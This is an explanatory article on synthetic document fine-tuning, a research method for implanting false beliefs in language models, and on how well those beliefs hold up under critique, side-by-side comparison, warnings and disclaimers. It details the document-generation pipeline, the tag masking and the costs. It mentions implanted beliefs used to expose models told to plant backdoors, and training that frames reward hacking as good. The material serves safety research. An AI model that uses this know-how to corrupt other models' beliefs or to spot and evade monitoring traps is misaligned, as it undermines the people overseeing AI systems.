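# How false beliefs implanted by synthetic document fine-tuning hold up under scrutiny

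## How a false belief is implanted and measured

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is a method for making a language model treat a chosen statement as true, even if it is false. Researchers have one model write thousands of documents that take the statement for granted, such as news reports, textbook passages and academic papers, and then train a second model on them as if they were ordinary text from the web. When asked about the subject, a model trained on a false statement will usually assert it and often supply supporting details. A user might then challenge the model by showing it the true account, asking it to look for errors, telling it that its training was false, or arguing with it over several turns. Plausible falsehoods mostly survive these challenges, but falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge of the world often do not.

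Most of the evidence comes from two studies. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, April 2025) describes the procedure and tests it on twelve false claims, mainly with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, October 2025) implants 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, whose weights anyone can download, and puts the implanted beliefs through a longer series of challenges. The second study builds on the same procedure, reuses several of the claims and tests, and shares two authors with the first, so it is not an independent check. Both models date from 2024 and are far less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026.

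Researchers implant false beliefs in models for safety research. Some build models with a known fault to study it, and such a model may need particular beliefs about itself or its situation. Others want to overwrite dangerous knowledge. Wang and colleagues taught Claude 3.5 Haiku wrong instructions for making ricin and methamphetamine, among other things, and when they bypassed its refusals, it almost always gave the wrong instructions. A false belief can also help expose bad behaviour. In one demonstration, researchers implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code marked with an "ignore" comment. A model instructed to plant backdoors then sometimes wrote such comments, which would give the backdoors away. False beliefs about a laboratory's security might likewise make a misbehaving model easier to monitor. The "ignore" comment demonstration worked even though the model could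 recognise the claim as false when asked to consider it. Other uses need a belief that lasts, because a deployed model is likely to encounter evidence of the truth and reason about it.

The same researchers advised caution about using the method outside research. Current models often express discomfort about being taught falsehoods, and if models come to expect that people routinely tamper with their beliefs, they may stop believing what people tell them. The researchers recommended telling any widely deployed model that it had undergone SDF, even without naming the implanted claims.

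### Pretraining, fine-tuning and system prompts

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's billions of numerical weights until it is good at predicting a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Most of what the model can state about physics or Kansas politics comes from this stage, and the model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which the text ends. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller body of text chosen for a purpose, such as turning a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. It doesn't change the weights, so its effect lasts only while the instructions are present.

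SDF combines features of both kinds of training. It happens after the model has become an assistant (which is what "Instruct" means in the name of the Llama model), but the training text looks like pretraining text and contains no conversations between a user and an assistant. The tests are conversations, so a model that gives the false answer has carried the claim over from one kind of text to another. Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two ways of changing what a model says that take less compute. The prompted model reads the false claim in its system prompt, and the edited model has had its weights changed with a targeted technique called AlphaEdit.

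### From a claim to 40,000 documents

The procedure starts with a universe context, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. Two claims from the October study illustrate what a universe context contains.

In August 2022, shortly after the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in *Dobbs*, 59 per cent of Kansas voters rejected "Value Them Both", an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. In the universe context that Slocum and colleagues wrote, the amendment is called "Value the Unborn" and passes by 52 per cent to 48. Unexpected turnout in the conservative west and south of the state offsets the suburbs, a six-week abortion ban that state courts had blocked takes effect at once, and legislatures elsewhere hurry to prepare similar amendments for 2024. All of this is false, but it is plausible enough that someone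 who had not followed the vote could easily accept it.

The other claim concerns gravity. Newton's law makes the attraction between two masses fall with the square of the distance between them:

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The implanted version of the law of gravity puts $r^3$ in the denominator and adds that Newton published it that way in the *Principia* in 1687. Doubling the distance cuts the true force to a quarter and the implanted one to an eighth. Many other facts depend on a claim like this. A single sentence stating an inverse cube law doesn't specify whether the length of a year on Earth would change or some other mechanism would keep it the same. A universe context can specify this, which is one reason both groups work from long descriptions, whereas most earlier work on editing models used isolated statements.

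The researchers also write a second universe context for the reference claim, the true statement that the implanted claim is supposed to displace. They use this context later, in the tests, and not to produce the documents.

A language model then extracts key facts from the false description. For each fact, it lists types of document where the fact might naturally appear, and expands each type into more specific ideas. With the Kansas claim, a key fact might be the 52–48 margin, a document type might be a newspaper's election analysis, and an idea might be an article on why rural turnout surprised pollsters. The model writes several full documents for each idea. Finally, it reviews every draft for flaws and rewrites it, which removes unfilled name placeholders and sentences that reveal the true fact.

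Wang and colleagues took most of this pipeline from earlier research at Anthropic and added the revision step themselves. They first reported that revision drastically changed how strongly the claims took hold, but corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not been given the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted the story they were meant to support, and revision had been repairing those contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision has a more modest benefit. Their other results did not change.

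The October study generated 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about \$80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the usual choice, and would cost about \$16 with the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano.

### Training on the documents

Training uses the pretraining objective, which adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts each next token in a document. If nothing more is done, the model learns the claim but also starts raising its subject unprompted, because so much of its recent training concerns that subject. For example, one implanted claim was that an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A user who then asks a general question about how the agency evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases may get an answer about Relyvrio.

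Slocum and colleagues used two remedies. They mixed the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages from a public collection called C4. They also put a short tag, DOCTAG, at the head of every synthetic document and masked it, which means that the tag itself does not count towards the training objective. In symbols, the quantity that training reduces for a document with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ is

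$$L = -\sum_{t\,\notin\,\text{tag}} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The model still uses the tag as context when predicting later tokens, but it never learns to produce the tag itself. According to the researchers, the model comes to associate bringing up the subject with the tag. Ordinary conversations have no tag, so the model mostly doesn't bring up the subject there, though it can still draw on the claim. The remedies work well, but the finished models still mention the subject somewhat more often than the original model does.

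The weight changes themselves were small in form. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains an addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. The rank is the number of columns in $B$, here 64. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, LoRA trains about one million numbers instead of 67 million. This reduces the computing resources needed for training, but it may also make SDF less effective. Wang and colleagues compared LoRA with training all the weights of the same Llama model on the egregious claims, and found that full training was better both at implanting the claims and at preserving the model's other abilities. Even with LoRA, SDF had little effect on Llama's general abilities in their tests, and the same was true of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This suggests that trained models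 don't hold to false claims simply because training has damaged their general abilities.

### Four classes of plausibility

Fine-tuning should override a weakly learned news item more easily than Newton's laws. To test this, Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 claims into four plausibility classes, roughly from easiest to hardest to implant.

| Class | Relation to what the model already learned | Example of an implanted claim | Number of claims |
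|---|---|---|---|
| After-cutoff events | The training data contain nothing that contradicts the claim | The December 2024 uprising against the Assad regime in Syria failed | 5 |
| Before-cutoff events | The claim contradicts reports in the training data, but no basic knowledge | Kansas voters passed the 2022 abortion amendment | 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | The claim sounds right and turns out wrong on inspection | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four | 5 |
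| Egregious falsehoods | The claim conflicts with basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | 9 |

The researchers sort the claims by judgement, and the egregious class is varied. It includes the claim that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places, but also the claim that New Zealand has a third main island, which a careless reader might not notice is false. Wang and colleagues, who had no class for subtle falsehoods, also classed the claim that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024 as egregious. An average over the class therefore covers claims of very different difficulty.

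Events after the model's training cutoff are at the easy end of the scale. The researchers picked true events that made news, such as Assad's fall, and these tended to be surprising. An unmodified model that has never read about such an event often finds the false version, in which nothing dramatic happened, more likely than the true one. It then scores as a believer before any fine-tuning, so SDF accounts for less of a high score in this class than in others.

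### How belief is scored

Wang and colleagues define belief in a fact loosely, as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts", and leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. Slocum and colleagues set a stricter standard for deep belief. The model should apply the claim to problems only indirectly related to it, maintain it under pressure, and represent it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge.

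The basic way to measure an implanted belief is to ask the model an open-ended question about the subject, without hinting that anything may be wrong. One question about the Kansas vote is whether it maintained or removed the existing protections in the state constitution. After training on the false account, Llama 3.3 70B answered that the vote removed them, gave the 52 per cent figure and mentioned the six-week ban. For gravity, the question can be a physics problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku, after training on the false law, solved one using the inverse cube law.

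Another language model acts as judge. It receives both universe contexts, the question and the answer, and decides which of the two accounts the answer agrees with. Its instructions for open-ended questions do not identify the false account. It can also return a verdict of "ambiguous", for answers that are vague, that could fit either account, or that contain invented details found in neither. The researchers discard those. With $I$ answers on the side of the implanted claim and $R$ on the side of the reference claim, the belief rate is

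$$\text{belief rate} = \frac{I}{I + R}$$

Suppose the judge assigns 60 answers out of 100 to the implanted claim and 20 to the reference claim, and finds 20 ambiguous. The belief rate is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent.

A model judge can make mistakes, but its results can be partly checked against multiple-choice questions, which can be marked without a judge. Both studies also used such questions, each with one true and one false option, and in the October study they gave results similar to those of the open-ended questions.

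The belief rate leaves out discarded answers, so a model that always commits itself and one that dodges half the questions can have the same rate. This was a problem with recent events, where models often responded that the event fell after their knowledge cutoff instead of answering. The trained models did so about 20 per cent of the time and the unmodified ones about 50 per cent. Comparing their belief rates covers only the questions each was willing to answer and misses that training made the model more likely to answer at all.

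## Asking the model to compare two accounts or find the error

An open-ended question about gravity or the Kansas vote gives the model no hint that a rival account exists, but two tougher tests do. In the side-by-side comparison, researchers show the model the true and false accounts together and have it choose between them. In the critique test, they show it only the false account and tell it that something in the account is wrong. In these tests, the model rejects some false claims that it affirms under open-ended questioning, and most of those claims are egregious.

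| Test | What the model reads of the truth | Does the wording raise the question of truth? | Room to reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended question | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Multiple choice | One short option | Only by offering two answers | No, the reply is a letter |
| Side-by-side comparison | The full true account | Yes | Yes |
| Critique | Nothing | Yes, with a warning of an error | Yes |

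### The side-by-side comparison

Wang and colleagues call this test Generative Distinguish, and Slocum and colleagues, who reuse it, call it Context Comparison. The researchers show the model both universe contexts for a claim without marking either as true. They ask it to reason about which is more likely to be true and pick one. The more often it picks the implanted account, the higher the score.

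Wang and colleagues designed their tests to differ in whether anything alerts the model that the claim might be fake and whether the model can reason in writing before it answers. The side-by-side comparison both alerts the model and lets it reason, and they expect real use to do the same.

Comparing the two accounts can also expose a false claim even if the model doesn't remember the truth, because the model only has to judge which account fits better with the rest of what it has learned. A model trained on physics textbooks has learned a great deal that fits only one of the two gravity laws.

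Supplying the true account does not by itself undo the training. When Wang and colleagues put it in the system prompt and ran their usual tests, the models switched to the true answers on multiple-choice questions, but their answers to open-ended questions changed much less. The side-by-side score didn't fall much either, which is less surprising because that test already includes the true account.

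In the April 2025 results, the side-by-side score was highest for claims about events after the knowledge cutoff, lower for less plausible claims about events before it, and lowest for egregious falsehoods. But on multiple-choice questions, the trained models favoured the implanted claim over the truth in all three classes. Slocum and colleagues found much the same in October with Llama 3.3 70B. Neither SDF nor prompting produced high side-by-side scores on egregious claims, though the open-ended and multiple-choice scores stayed high. Testing with only those easier questions would have made the egregious beliefs look much firmer than they were.

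For each claim, the researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that scored best on this same comparison, which gave the prompted model an advantage. Even with the best prompt, an unmodified Llama did not reliably prefer an egregious falsehood when it was shown alongside the truth.

The side-by-side test and open-ended questions can give different results. For the claim that reviewers skip code marked with an "ignore" comment, the side-by-side score in the April study was near zero. In the October study, Llama trained on 40,000 documents for a similar claim had a belief rate of 80 per cent on open-ended questions. The studies used different models by default, so this gap is only a rough indication of how much the tests differ.

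### What moves the score

Training on more documents can raise a low score on this test. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. By 10,000, the open-ended and multiple-choice scores for subtle and before-cutoff claims were already high, but the side-by-side scores kept rising with more documents. The side-by-side comparison therefore detects differences in how strongly a claim was implanted that easier questions miss.

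The comparison test may also measure things that have little to do with belief. When the researchers rewrote the training documents in everyday language, without technical terms, scores fell on some tests, most clearly on this one. They point out that the universe contexts shown in the comparison are highly technical, so a model trained on plain language encounters the claim in unfamiliar wording. The rewritten documents were also more generic, which makes the result harder to interpret, but some of the score probably reflects how closely the account shown resembles the training text.

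Wang and colleagues trained one model on a million tokens of reworded universe contexts and another on a million tokens of the usual varied documents, and the two did about equally well on the side-by-side comparison. The false account in that test is the universe context, so the first model had already seen versions of the text it was later asked to judge. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents made little difference to how models answered direct questions but a large difference to whether they applied the claim to related problems. A model can therefore do well on the side-by-side comparison, the hardest of the question tests, without having connected the claim to much else.

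### Gravity in use and under examination

The inverse-cube law is the clearest case of a claim that a model uses and then rejects. Suppose a problem asks for the force between two masses of 1,000 kilograms, ten metres apart. The true law gives about $6.7 \times 10^{-7}$ newtons:

$$F = \frac{(6.67 \times 10^{-11})(1000)(1000)}{10^2}$$

With $10^3$ in the denominator, the answer is a tenth of that. The arithmetic is just as easy, so a model that has learned the cube can finish the problem without getting stuck.

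A model that checked the implanted inverse-cube law of gravity would find several contradictions with known physics. With the usual units of $G$, the formula doesn't produce a force in newtons. Under an inverse-cube pull, a planet on a circular orbit would spiral into the Sun or away from it after the slightest nudge. But a model, like a student, can solve the problem without checking any of this.

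Wang and colleagues' Claude 3.5 Haiku had used an inverse-cube law of gravity in a physics problem, but it recognised the law as false when they showed it both accounts and asked which was true. Slocum and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in Llama 3.3 70B. Their model used the false law in physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find exoplanets. Yet when they asked the model to criticise a text containing the law, it identified the law as false.

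So the split appears in more than one model and with more than one way of raising the question. The critique result is the more informative of the two because the model had to find the error using what it already knew, without being given the true law.

### Finding the error in a text

In the critique test, Slocum and colleagues ask the trained model an open-ended question and get an answer that agrees with the implanted claim. They then ask the model to say what is false in that answer and to answer the question again. A judge scores the new answer in the usual way, so a model that finds only a minor fault and repeats the false claim still counts as believing it.

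The instruction strongly hints that the text contains an error. In the version in the published transcripts, the researchers tell the model that the text came from "a different language model with some false beliefs" and ask what precisely is false, rather than whether anything is. A model that was only guessing where the error was would start with the main claim.

Asking the model to compare two accounts or find the error substantially reduced the belief rate for egregious claims. The rate fell much less for more plausible claims, and the fine-tuned models typically failed to identify the falsehood in them. Prompted models were far less likely to keep the false claim, and often abandoned it as soon as they had to look for an error.

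In the Kansas example, the trained Llama failed to find the falsehood. It had repeated the false account of the vote, including the six-week abortion ban, and had mentioned opposition in suburbs "like Camden County". The result, the margin and the amendment's name were all wrong, and Kansas has no Camden County.

When asked to find the error, the model questioned only a detail, the text's description of the ban. It first treated the description as wrong, then confirmed it, and ended by saying it was unclear whether the ban was still blocked. It did not question the false claim that the amendment had passed, and repeated that claim in its final answer.

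The prompted model first gave the same false result, because its system prompt contained the false account. Given the same request, it identified that result as the error, corrected the amendment's name and gave the correct share of votes against it. This model was the same Llama without the fine-tuning, so the correct result must have been in the original weights. After SDF, the request no longer elicited that result, at least in this transcript.

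That comparison matters because a false belief's survival is stronger evidence in some classes than in others. A model that has never read about Assad's fall has no true account to recover, so its failure to find the error is weak evidence of how firmly it holds the false one. The Kansas vote took place before the cutoff and the original model knew the outcome, so the false claim had to hold up against what the model had already learned.

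Slocum and colleagues also told the model either that it had written the text itself or that a different model had. The text was equally false in both versions, and the evidence against it was the same. Attributing the text to another model reduced belief more, though the difference was moderate and appeared only in some cases. Perhaps chat models tend to stand by what they have already written in a conversation.

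### Why a model might use a claim it rejects

In the gravity case, at least, training did not erase the true law. In the critique test, the model faulted the inverse-cube law even though nothing in the text it was given contradicted that law. It could hardly have done so with no trace of the inverse-square law left. There are still several ways a model could keep the truth and yet work from the falsehood.

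The model may recall the cubic formula for gravity without checking it. Training on thousands of documents has made that formula the easiest to recall, and an ordinary physics problem doesn't prompt the model to question it. The model would then be able to judge the formula correctly, but would do so only when asked. If so, extra reasoning should help, since the model could use it to check. In Qwen3-32B, however, extra reasoning barely changed the score, even on the side-by-side comparison. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the reasoning experiments used six claims, of which only two were egregious, and neither of those was about gravity.

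Alternatively, the model may store both accounts without a settled belief in either. It would then use the inverse-cube law in a physics problem, which resembles the contexts where the synthetic documents used that law, and the inverse-square law when asked whether the law is true, because that question resembles a lot of older text about Newton. If so, the model has no more accurate belief that it fails to use when it answers falsely.

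These two explanations predict the same answers on every test described so far. A question that assumed the true law while asking about something else would help distinguish them, because it would present the true account without asking whether it is true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, questions of this kind. One of their false claims was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A user then mentions that the city is on the Atlantic coast and asks for the best ferry routes for viewing the skyline. To stay consistent with the false claim, the model has to contradict the user about the city's location, which the user didn't ask about.

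The researchers grouped such questions with others that openly present the contradiction and ask the model to reconcile it, so the combined score doesn't show how models did on either kind alone. Their results do show that testing only whether a model can reason from a false claim can miss differences in how firmly it keeps to that claim. They compared 25 ordinary SDF models, each trained on a single claim, with one model trained to accept whatever claim appeared in a special part of its prompt. On questions that required reasoning from the claim, the prompt-based model came close to the SDF models, except on events after the cutoff. On questions that assumed the truth, the SDF models kept to the false claim more often in every plausibility class.

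A third possibility is that the model's answer depends more on the form of the question than on anything the model has stored. Asking it to find the false belief in a text encourages it to reject the text's main claim. Some verdicts changed when the researchers changed only the framing, by naming a different author, which is consistent with this explanation.

The form of the request cannot be the whole explanation, however. The researchers used the same kind of request for every claim, yet the model gave up the inverse-cube law and kept believing the Kansas result, so the subject matter must have made the difference. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly suggests that whether a belief shifts with context probably depends mostly on its content and not on how the model acquired it. Beliefs from ordinary pretraining may vary in the same way, and researchers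 face much the same problem in establishing what a model believes whether or not it has been fine-tuned.

A simple control would show how much the hint contributes. Researchers could give an unmodified model a correct passage about gravity, tell it that the passage came from a model with false beliefs, and count how often it rejected the inverse-square law. If it did so often, the critique test would be measuring obedience as well as knowledge, and some of the egregious claims that failed the test might have failed because the model followed the hint. Even if it rarely did so, researchers still wouldn't know whether the fine-tuned model recalls the false claim without checking it or stores two accounts. Sutradhar and Roger argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model believes a claim or has only learned to follow it. The gravity results illustrate this difficulty, since the same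 model appears to do one or the other depending on the question.

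## Telling the model that its training contained falsehoods

In the critique test, the model looks for an error in a text it is given. Researchers can also warn the model that its own training contained falsehoods. They can do this after training, when they question the model, or during training, by labelling the documents as false. In the 2025 experiments, neither kind of warning did much to reduce the model's belief in plausible claims.

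### A warning before the question

Both main studies put nearly the same warning in the system prompt. It opens with "You were just finetuned on something false" and tells the model to reason from first principles. The October version also asks the model for what it actually believes rather than what training taught it. Neither version names the false claim or its subject.

Wang and colleagues, whose default model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, combined the warning with the side-by-side comparison. The score fell only slightly, even though the model was shown the true account and told that its training had included something false. They also tried the reverse message, telling the model that its training was true and that it should answer according to what it had just learned, and the score rose. Since the score moved in the direction of each message, some of the small drop after the warning may have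 come from the model simply complying, without re-examining the claim.

Slocum and colleagues warned Llama 3.3 70B that its training contained falsehoods before asking it open-ended questions. The belief rate fell slightly in the fine-tuned models and substantially in the prompted models. In the fine-tuned models, belief in egregious claims was again the least secure.

When the researchers asked about the Kansas vote under this warning, the fine-tuned Llama replied that "according to verified information" the amendment had passed by 52 per cent to 48. The prompted model answered that voters had rejected it, and gave the amendment's real name. The model edited with AlphaEdit wrote that it was "not bound by any finetuning" and also gave the true result, although the researchers had edited its weights to produce the false one. AlphaEdit often fails to implant a coherent claim, so this answer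 is weak evidence of the warning's effect.

The prompted model had an easier task because it could recover the truth by disregarding its instructions. The fine-tuned model had no such instructions to disregard, since the claim was stored in its weights with everything else it had learned.

More explicit warnings lowered belief slightly more in the fine-tuned models. Slocum and colleagues wrote three versions, each adding to the one before. The first only asked the model to scrutinise its knowledge before answering, which barely affected the fine-tuned models but substantially lowered belief in the prompted ones. The second added that some of the model's recent answers had supported a false belief. The third added that fine-tuning had taught the model something false, so it should cross-examine even what it deeply believed.

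The researchers also moved the request for scrutiny from the system prompt to the user's message. It worked about as well there, with a slight improvement mainly in prompted models. All of these warnings had far less effect than detailed evidence against the particular claim.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, later used the same warning on a different sort of belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or some 200 million tokens, ten times the amount in the October study. The documents presented reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is marked, as good behaviour that helps developers find such flaws. They also included invented facts about industry standards and company programmes.

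Even when warned that its training contained falsehoods, the trained model gave answers in line with the documents significantly more often than the unmodified Llama did. The belief was partly a value judgement, so beliefs that go beyond plain factual claims can also resist the warning. However, the belief was not deep in every respect, since it failed to steer later training as the researchers had hoped.

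### Why a general warning may change so little

A warning of this kind leaves the model to work out which of its beliefs is false. Suppose that it treats $N$ statements as true, learns that exactly one of them is false, and has no means of telling them apart. For any particular statement,

$$P(\text{this is the false one}) = \frac{1}{N}$$

With 100,000 such statements, a model that reasoned perfectly would lower its confidence in the Kansas result by a thousandth of a percentage point after the warning, which would hardly change its answer.

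If someone warns a model that its training contained falsehoods and immediately asks about Kansas, the warning is probably about Kansas, and a person would infer this. But even a model that made the same inference would need some way to check the claim, and first principles are little help in checking an election result. They are more useful for checking a claim about gravity, because an inverse-cube law would have consequences that conflict with other physics. This may be part of the reason that egregious claims hold up less well after the warning.

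The model may never have connected the warning with the claim, so a small drop in the belief rate doesn't show that it examined the claim and reaffirmed it. A more direct test is to ask the model which claim was implanted.

### Asking the model to name the claim

Slocum and colleagues told models that their recent fine-tuning had included false information and asked them to identify it. They then counted how often the replies gave specifics about the implanted claim.

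Asking a model just once to name the implanted claim rarely worked well. Models trained only on the synthetic documents could name it in some subject areas. Mixing in ordinary web pages made this less common, and adding the masked DOCTAG almost eliminated it. The standard procedure included both measures, so the models in the main robustness tests could hardly ever name the implanted claim.

Longer questioning worked better. The researchers had a second language model talk with the trained one for four turns. The second model didn't know the subject of the claim and was told only to help the trained model work out what the claim might be. These conversations could lead the trained model to the right claim.

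In a control experiment, the researchers told the models that the recent fine-tuning had contained *true* information and again asked what it was. The models mentioned the implanted claim about as often as before. They should have mentioned it less if they had been searching their beliefs for something false, so their earlier answers probably have another explanation.

The researchers attribute the result to the prominence of the claim's subject. A trained model already tends to bring the subject up unprompted, and being asked to guess what its recent training contained gives it another chance to do so. One published reply shows how little the model may have recognised. The model said that exact false facts were hard to pinpoint, then listed areas where errors might occur. Under medical research, it gave the example of Relyvrio, the ALS drug in one of the implanted claims. It said that developments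 around the drug might be open to "varying interpretations", but not that anything it believed about the drug was false.

One question that worked particularly well was whether the model had any surprising or unconventional beliefs. Models often answered by naming the implanted claim. Words that express surprise were much more common in the training documents than in ordinary web text, so the models had probably learned that the claim was surprising along with the claim itself. Slocum and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions of the claim as surprising out of the documents when using SDF to build models for auditing exercises. Otherwise an auditor can find the hidden claim with a question that wouldn't work on a naturally acquired belief.

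Some researchers want implanted information to be more prominent. For *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, mainly with OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Their models could recall implanted information when asked directly but often failed to use it in the evaluations it was meant for. To make the information surface more readily, the researchers dropped DOCTAG and, in some experiments, the web pages too. Judging by the October results, these changes should also make it easier for the model to name an implanted claim.

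Fine-tuned models have some insight into what training has done to them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make decisions for fictional characters according to hidden preferences. With sustained training, the models could come to report these preferences accurately, although nobody had trained them to. The representation of the preferences also shifted to earlier layers during training, possibly to where the model's existing mechanisms for describing things could access it.

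An SDF model can readily state an implanted claim, just as those models could state a preference. But to identify the claim as implanted, it would also need some record of where the claim came from, or some sign that distinguished it from what the model learned in pretraining.

### Marking the documents as false during training

A warning at question time comes after the model has already learned the claim. If the model knew during training that the documents were false, it might discount them as it learned. Slocum and colleagues tested whether future models that recognise synthetic documents would be harder to deceive by making a model aware that its training documents were synthetic.

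They first tested whether general knowledge of the technique would make a difference. To imitate a model that has read about SDF in its pretraining data, they trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the April 2025 study, with references to the test claims removed, before implanting a claim. Separately, they pasted the study into the system prompt of models that had already undergone SDF. Neither step lowered belief in the implanted claims. However, a model can know that a technique exists without noticing its use, and the paraphrases contained no warning that the next batch of documents would use it.

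In the next experiments, the researchers added a disclaimer to each document. A short version said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were untrue. Another called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The researchers also trained models on synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant, with a disclaimer in either the user's message or the reply.

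In the last set, the researchers summarised the false account, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. They did this in both documents and conversations. At test time, they removed the instruction and asked questions as usual.

| What the researchers added | Egregious claims | More plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training on descriptions of SDF | No decrease | No decrease |
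| Disclaimer on every document | Weaker belief | Little or no change |
| Disclaimer in every conversation | Weaker belief | No change |
| Instruction to pretend, in documents | Implantation blocked | Lower side-by-side scores, but implantation not fully blocked |
| Instruction to pretend, in conversations | Implantation blocked | Implantation blocked |

When the researchers asked the models whether documents with these disclaimers were trustworthy, the models noticed the disclaimers and recognised that the contents were false, so poor reading doesn't explain why the disclaimers failed. During training, the models either didn't apply this ability or applied it and absorbed the claims anyway.

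This is less surprising because the training objective ignores whether a text is true. A false report of the Kansas vote contains the same words with or without a disclaimer above it, and the model predicts them better if it readily recalls the 52 per cent result. It could in principle learn to produce that result only after a disclaimer, much as it learns to raise the subject mainly after DOCTAG. In practice it didn't, except to some extent with egregious claims, where it already had strong contrary knowledge.

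Other signs of unreliability made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, fictional or absent, and the models learned the claims equally well. They also asked the unmodified Llama to rate how machine-written a sample of the documents looked. On most subjects it gave them high ratings, often nearly as high as those for documents that carried an explicit warning, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Afterwards, the trained models rated documents on the subject they had been trained on as more realistic than the original model had, and for the Kansas and Relyvrio claims they rated them as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

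### Why pretending blocks the claim

Slocum and colleagues suggest that an instruction to pretend gives the model a role to play, and that training then changes the part of the model that handles role-play, leaving its ordinary truthful behaviour alone. Neither the conversational format nor the instruction is enough to explain the result by itself, because disclaimers in conversations had no such effect, and the model still partly believed the more plausible claims when the instruction appeared in documents.

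A simpler explanation is also possible, and the two may both apply. The system prompt in the pretending conversations contained the false account. An unmodified Llama with such a prompt already gives false answers to most direct questions, so it can predict much of the training conversation without any change to its weights. Training changes weights in proportion to the remaining prediction errors, and here the errors about the claim would have been small. A short disclaimer contains none of the claim's details, so the model has to learn them through changes to its weights.

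An experiment by Sutradhar and Roger offers some support. They trained their prompt-based version of Qwen3-8B with a statement of each document's claim placed before the document, and no instruction to pretend. They compared three learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. At the lowest rate, the model went along with a claim in the prompt, but without the prompt it believed the claim no more than an untrained model did. At the two higher rates, it began to believe the claim even when the prompt omitted it.

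Stating a claim in advance can therefore keep it out of a model's general beliefs, but only if training is gentle enough. This is consistent with the simpler explanation but doesn't prove it. The longer disclaimer also summarised the false account, but it failed to protect the model. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by repeating the pretending experiment with the false account still in the system prompt but without the instruction to pretend.

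### The dispute between Kulveit and Marks

These experiments bear on a public exchange that followed the April 2025 study, in which Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, called the technique a bad idea, partly because he expected the implanted beliefs to be brittle. He thought the falsehoods would often change only a surface layer of the model's responses, and that a deeper predictive layer probably detected that the documents sounded synthetic. He compared such a model to party members in the Soviet Union, who learned what *Pravda* printed and repeated it when expected to, without necessarily believing it. He argued that spontaneous reflection might expose many of the implanted claims as lies.

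Sam Marks, an author of both main studies, considered the question open but didn't find the comparison persuasive. He pointed out that the chatbot asserted the claims in conversation even though the researchers had not trained it to recite them. When they told the model about the technique and asked what was actually true, it couldn't identify which beliefs were synthetic and kept answering in line with them. Marks accepted that this evidence could still be misleading.

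Kulveit replied that developers had already run something like a natural experiment by fine-tuning some models on false or misleading statements about the models themselves, such as that they have no goals or no self-awareness. He said the models tend to repeat these statements but sometimes come to doubt them with guidance or reasoning. He therefore doubted that such beliefs would remain stable as models became better at examining their own thinking.

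For the models tested so far, the October results mostly support Marks. Kulveit was right that a model can tell the documents are synthetic, since Llama rated them that way, but this didn't stop it from learning plausible claims. Marks's statement that models can't pick out their synthetic beliefs needs some qualification, because four turns of questioning could draw out the claim. But the control with supposedly true information suggests that the models were reporting what was prominent rather than what they had found to be false. The results for egregious claims are closer to Kulveit's description.

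Kulveit's prediction about more capable models is harder to dismiss. Sutradhar and Roger tested models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, and they expect that larger models may have stronger prior knowledge, better introspection and a greater ability to detect when a claim in the prompt conflicts with that knowledge. They raise this as a possible obstacle to their prompt-based method, but the same abilities could also make a model less likely to accept a claim trained into its weights.

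Marks and Kulveit also disagreed about disclosure. Marks argued that telling a widely deployed model about SDF would remove most of the harm to trust. He compared it to a virology lecturer who announces on the first day that the course will contain some false information, to hinder anyone planning to misuse the material. Students would probably still trust the lecturer about other things. Kulveit thought the announcement could make the harm worse. Pretraining data and user messages inevitably contain lies, but developers control fine-tuning, and it is the channel a model has most reason to trust. A model that learns its developers lie in fine-tuning might come to distrust everything, or reason unstably about which signals are false.

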